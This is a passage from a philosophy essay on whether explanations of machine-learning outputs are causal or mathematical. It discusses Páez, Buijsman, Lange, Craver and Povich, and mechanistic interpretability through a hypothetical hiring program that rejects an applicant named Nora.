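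Erasmus and colleagues discuss the network's design under a different account of explanation. They explain a single classification by deriving it from the image and the network's weights, and they cite the training procedure and data only to explain why the network is usually right. Nothing in the causal account requires this division, though. The training run produced the weights before the classification happened, so a longer causal history of the classification would include training.

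Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that talk of causes inside a network is "purely analogical". Each unit passes a number to the next, not a physical mark. The computer's circuits contain real causes, but Páez sees no way to match them with the operations in the network's hidden layers, and each run may use different physical parts.

That last point doesn't show that causes are missing. If the company runs Nora's application twice, different memory cells may hold her 1.5 years each time, but each run still has its own chain of physical events. The match between circuits and numbers isn't so mysterious either, since engineers build computers so that certain physical states stand for certain numbers.

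Páez also objects that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different sets of weights would give equally accurate predictions. This would be a serious problem for somebody who had to infer the weights from the training data, but the company can read them from the file where it stored them.

Páez has a better objection to the derivation from weights. Hempel required an explanation to include at least one law, and laws are general, whereas a list of weights describes one particular network. This is a reason not to treat the weights as laws, but the calculation could still be causal. Páez himself suggests that Woodward's account suits networks better than Salmon's.

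### Models as mathematics

Buijsman agrees with Páez that causal language is out of place, and gives two arguments. The first is that a machine-learning system approximates a mathematical function, and when we ask for an explanation, we want to understand that function. In the program that multiplies job length by 1.2 and adds 0.3 for each reference, Nora gets 2.1 because 1.2 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 2.1, and that equation is true without any event causing it to be.

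The second argument is about software in general. The same program can run on many computers, so it can't be identical to what happens in any one of them. A computer can also run a program wrongly, which makes sense only if the program is a separate standard for what the computer should do. Several philosophers therefore regard software as an abstract specification that people create for a purpose and that machines can carry out. Machine-learning systems are software, so Buijsman concludes that their outputs depend on the inputs, the data and the optimiser but aren't caused by them. He accepts that causes operate in every machine that runs the system.

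Both arguments depend on what we are trying to explain. The value of a function for Nora's features has no date and would be the same if nobody ever calculated it, whereas her rejection happened on a particular day. Suppose the program should return 3.3 for Aron, but a faulty memory chip makes the computer return 2.3 and the company rejects him. The function can't explain his rejection, because its value is 3.3. Buijsman allows for this by saying that the abstract system and the machine are sure to agree only if there are no bugs or malfunctions. But if we need a cause to explain Aron's rejection when the chip fails, it would be odd if Nora's rejection had no cause just because the chip worked.

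Buijsman still wants to say what would happen if someone changed part of a system, so he adapts Woodward's conditions for an intervention. For Woodward, an intervention changes one thing, X, to find out whether another, Y, depends on it. The table applies the four conditions to a change in the company's loss, where X is the loss and Y is Nora's result.

| Woodward's condition | Buijsman's version | In Nora's case |
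|---|---|---|
| The intervention causes X to change | We consider a situation in which X is different | The loss is squared error instead of absolute error |
| It overrides everything else that would have set X | X no longer depends on outside factors | The loss stays the same whatever the engineers would have preferred |
| It affects Y only through X | A change to the system has no side route to the output | The new loss affects her only through training |
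| It is independent of other causes of Y that bypass X | The change is unrelated to other parts of the system | The company doesn't time the switch to coincide with new records |

Buijsman thinks a machine-learning system can guarantee the third condition, because changed data can affect the learned function only through the optimiser. This is right for the function, but a company's decision also depends on other things, such as the cut-off it applies. Suppose a company sends its engineers one memo telling them to switch to squared error and raise the cut-off from 3 years to 5. The program now predicts 4 years for Nora and still rejects her, so the loss seems to make no difference, although she would have been accepted if only the loss had changed. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering version of GPT-4o broke the same condition, because it undid several changes at once.

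Buijsman also points out that the easiest way to learn what a different input or dataset would do is to try it on a real computer. People can therefore make these changes physically, with physical results, so we can put the word "causes" back into Woodward's conditions, at least for the company's actual system.

### The company's choice and the theorem

This leads to a simpler position, on which choosing a loss is an ordinary event that causes the later model. In March, an engineer types the name of the loss into the training code. The computer trains the model and stores its parameters in a file. In June, the company loads the file and the program rejects Nora. Each step happens at a particular time and leads to the next. Buijsman could accept this account without giving up his view of software, because it describes what people and machines did.

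The theorem that the median minimises absolute error is not one of these steps, because it didn't happen at a particular time and the company couldn't have prevented it. Two training runs for people with Nora's features show what the theorem adds. Both are based on the five employees who stayed for 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 years. At any prediction between these values, the slope of the average absolute error is the share of employees who stayed for less time than predicted minus the share who stayed longer.

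The first run starts with a prediction of 0. All five employees stayed longer, so the slope is −1 and the prediction rises. Once the prediction passes 1 year, two employees stayed for less time than predicted and three stayed longer, so the slope is −0.2 and the prediction rises more slowly. Above 2 years the slope would be positive, so the prediction settles at 2, as long as the steps get smaller. The second run starts at 10 years, where the slope is 0.6. The prediction falls quickly to 3, then more slowly to 2.

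As with Lange's two pendulums, each run's history explains how that run got to 2 years, but only the theorem explains why both did. The theorem also covers methods that don't use slopes. An engineer who tried every prediction from 0 to 15 years in steps of a tenth of a year and kept the best one would also get 2.

The company's choice of loss function explains why the program predicts 2 years for Nora rather than 4, and the theorem explains why that choice leads to 2. We need both explanations. The theorem is equally true at companies that use squared error, so it can't explain Nora's prediction on its own, and we need it to know which prediction the company's choice favours.

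Some philosophers would still call the whole explanation causal. Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024) argue that Lange's supposedly mathematical explanations of physical facts are essentially causal. In Nora's case, one could say that the theorem only summarises where the slopes push each run. But that doesn't cover the engineer who tried every value, because no slope pushed anything there. Craver and Povich offer a better description, treating the mathematical and the causal as two aspects of one explanation rather than rival kinds. On that view, Kasirzadeh was right that the explanation of an output includes something non-causal, but it is the link between a cause and its effect, not a further influence on the result.

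### Reading the mathematics backwards

Explanations usually run in one direction, even when the equations they use can be solved in either. If we know the height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of the shadow and explain why it is that long. We can also calculate the height from the shadow and the angle, but this doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall.

Craver and Povich show that all of Lange's examples have this problem. Suppose Mary has shared her strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. Since 3 does not divide 23, she can't have had 23 strawberries. This argument is valid and uses the same mathematical fact as Lange's original, but it doesn't explain how many strawberries Mary had. In *A conventionalist account of distinctively mathematical explanation*, Povich gives the general method, which is to swap the fact to be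 explained with the empirical premise and negate both. Craver and Povich conclude that mathematics can't supply the direction of an explanation, which has to come from facts about the world, such as the fact that the children's portions came from Mary's pile.

They make an exception for plans. If Mary bakes 24 biscuits because she wants to share them equally among three children, the equal sharing does help explain the number. Similarly, if a company chose absolute error because it wanted to turn away people like Nora, the output it wanted explains its choice of loss. This is still a causal explanation in the usual direction, because the company wanted the result before it chose the loss.

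Lange replied that a genuine explanation relies on an empirical fact that people understand to be part of the task or arrangement being explained, and a reversed one doesn't. Mary's task includes having 23 strawberries but not succeeding at dividing them. In *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020), Povich finds this reply unsatisfactory, partly because we can build almost anything into a question. We could ask why Mary, given that she shared her strawberries equally among three children, didn't start with 23. The equal sharing is now part of what the question is about, but it is still only evidence of how many she had. Craver and Povich had already pointed out that rewording the questions in this way doesn't remove the problem.

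### Does the output leave the input open?

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley answer that the dependence is definite in only one direction, and Jansson and Saatsi argue along similar lines. Nora's average of 1.5 years and single reference determine the program's output of 2.1. But 2.1 doesn't determine her features, because somebody with an average of 1.25 years and two references would get the same number. So there is a definite answer to how changing the input would change the output, but often none to which input a different output would require.

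Lange (2021) argues that this and several related attempts fail. Buijsman reports two of Lange's examples. In the first, a rock breaks a window. If the window hadn't broken, the most likely reason would be that nobody threw the rock, so we can make a fairly definite statement from effect to cause. In the second, a mother with 23 strawberries gives each child 7 and has 2 left. We can work out from these numbers that she has (23 − 2)/7 = 3 children. The answer is definite, but the leftover strawberries don't explain how many children she has.

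The company's first program is an even simpler counterexample. It only multiplied average job length by 1.4, so we can deduce from Nora's output of 2.1 that her jobs lasted 1.5 years on average. But the output doesn't explain why her jobs were short.

Buijsman adds that tools for counterfactual explanation calculate backwards from a desired output. Given a measure of distance between applicants, they find the nearest input that would produce that output, such as the average of 2.25 years that would have got Nora the job. This gives a definite statement about what the input would be if the output were different. The statement is useful to Nora because changing her average would change the program's output, not the other way round.

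We can also sometimes calculate training data from a model. Suppose we know that the company used squared error, that the prediction for people like Nora is exactly the mean, 4 years, and that four of the five past employees stayed for 1, 1, 2 and 3 years. The total must be 20, so the fifth stayed for 13. Under absolute error, the prediction would be 2, and we could infer only that he stayed for at least 2 years. Whether we can recover the data from the prediction can therefore depend on the loss, but the prediction doesn't explain why he stayed so long in either case.

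### The order of execution

Buijsman's own answer is that a program's instructions run in order. The data must exist before the optimiser can use them, and the optimiser must finish before the trained program can score anyone. A value in the first line of code can't depend on a value computed in the last. Changing Nora's 2.1 to 3 by hand while the program is running won't alter her job history or the company's records.

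Training is more complicated, because the program's predictions affect its parameters, which then affect its later predictions. Buijsman handles this by writing out each repetition as a separate step, so that the prediction at one step affects the parameters at the next and no step affects an earlier one.

The order of the steps rules out explaining an earlier step by a later one, but it can't show which earlier steps affected the result. The program may read Nora's name before her job history even though her name has no effect on her score. To find out which steps mattered, we still have to ask what would have changed the result.

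The answer also brings Buijsman's position closer to the causal one than it first appears. He says that we can rely on the direction of causation in the machines that run the program. If the explanation gets its direction from that causation, then even on his account it depends partly on causation.

Buijsman concedes that his answer doesn't cover some explanations, such as the fairness theorem for risk scores and the attempt to explain why large networks in general don't overfit. Neither explanation is about a particular program, so neither has steps to put in order. Buijsman, like Lange, therefore thinks that different explanations get their direction from different sources. He rejects the idea that explanations in machine learning always run from simpler concepts to more complex ones, because a program may well predict something simple from something complicated.

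Buijsman may concede more than necessary. In the earlier example of a court's program, the base rates explain why the false-positive rates differ. We could also derive the difference in base rates from the difference in false-positive rates, but that would be a bad explanation of why one group reoffends more, because the defendants' behaviour helps to determine the error rates and not the reverse. The explanation therefore has a direction in this case, although the direction comes from the defendants and not from the software. Buijsman's concession still holds for the question of why no program could ever meet all the fairness conditions, because no such sequence of events is involved.

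### Explaining an output by causes inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does by finding out how its internal parts produce the output. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi agree with Buijsman that networks are mathematical objects, but they think researchers should study them by experiment, as natural scientists study the weather.

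They define the field by four requirements. An explanation must be about the network itself, not the larger system around it. It must also refer to real things, give the causal steps without gaps, and be falsifiable. They contrast this with explanations that cite a purpose or a general law. For example, "all metals expand when heated" explains why a rod got longer by citing a law. A mechanistic explanation would say that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases the average space between them. "Programs that minimise absolute error predict medians" is more like the law about metals.

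Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* describes how researchers at OpenAI studied a group of units that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Units in the early layers respond to simple patterns. Later units combine these into lines and early curves, and units after that combine them into full curves. This arrangement developed during training, without any programmer planning it. Rabiza treats units as mathematical abstractions of parts of the physical hardware, which is one way to answer Páez's complaint that a network contains no real mechanism.

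Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a faithful explanation has to match a program's intermediate steps as well as its output. Suppose one program calculates Nora's 2.1 by adding 1.8 for job length and 0.3 for her reference. Another multiplies her job length by 4, adds the number of references to get 7, and multiplies the total by 0.3. The two programs always give the same answer, but the explanation "It added 1.8 and 0.3" is true only of the first.

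Researchers can test such an explanation by changing an intermediate value and observing the output. In the first program, they could replace Nora's job-length value of 1.8 with Aron's 3.0. Her output would rise to 3.3, and she would pass. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it gives good evidence that job length affects her score inside the program.

The requirement to explain only the network leaves out part of Nora's case. The 3-year cut-off may be in separate code, so a complete account of the network would explain her predicted stay but not her rejection. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this limit, since people usually deal with whole systems rather than bare models.

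An account of how the network works also leaves out why training made it work that way. For Clara, squared and absolute error both lead to a prediction of 2 years. Programs trained with either loss could reach that prediction by the same internal steps, and the mechanistic explanation would then be the same for both. Nora's prediction is 2 years under one loss and 4 under the other. Researchers could trace every step inside either program, but to explain why those steps lead to 2 and not 4, they would have to look at how the company trained it.
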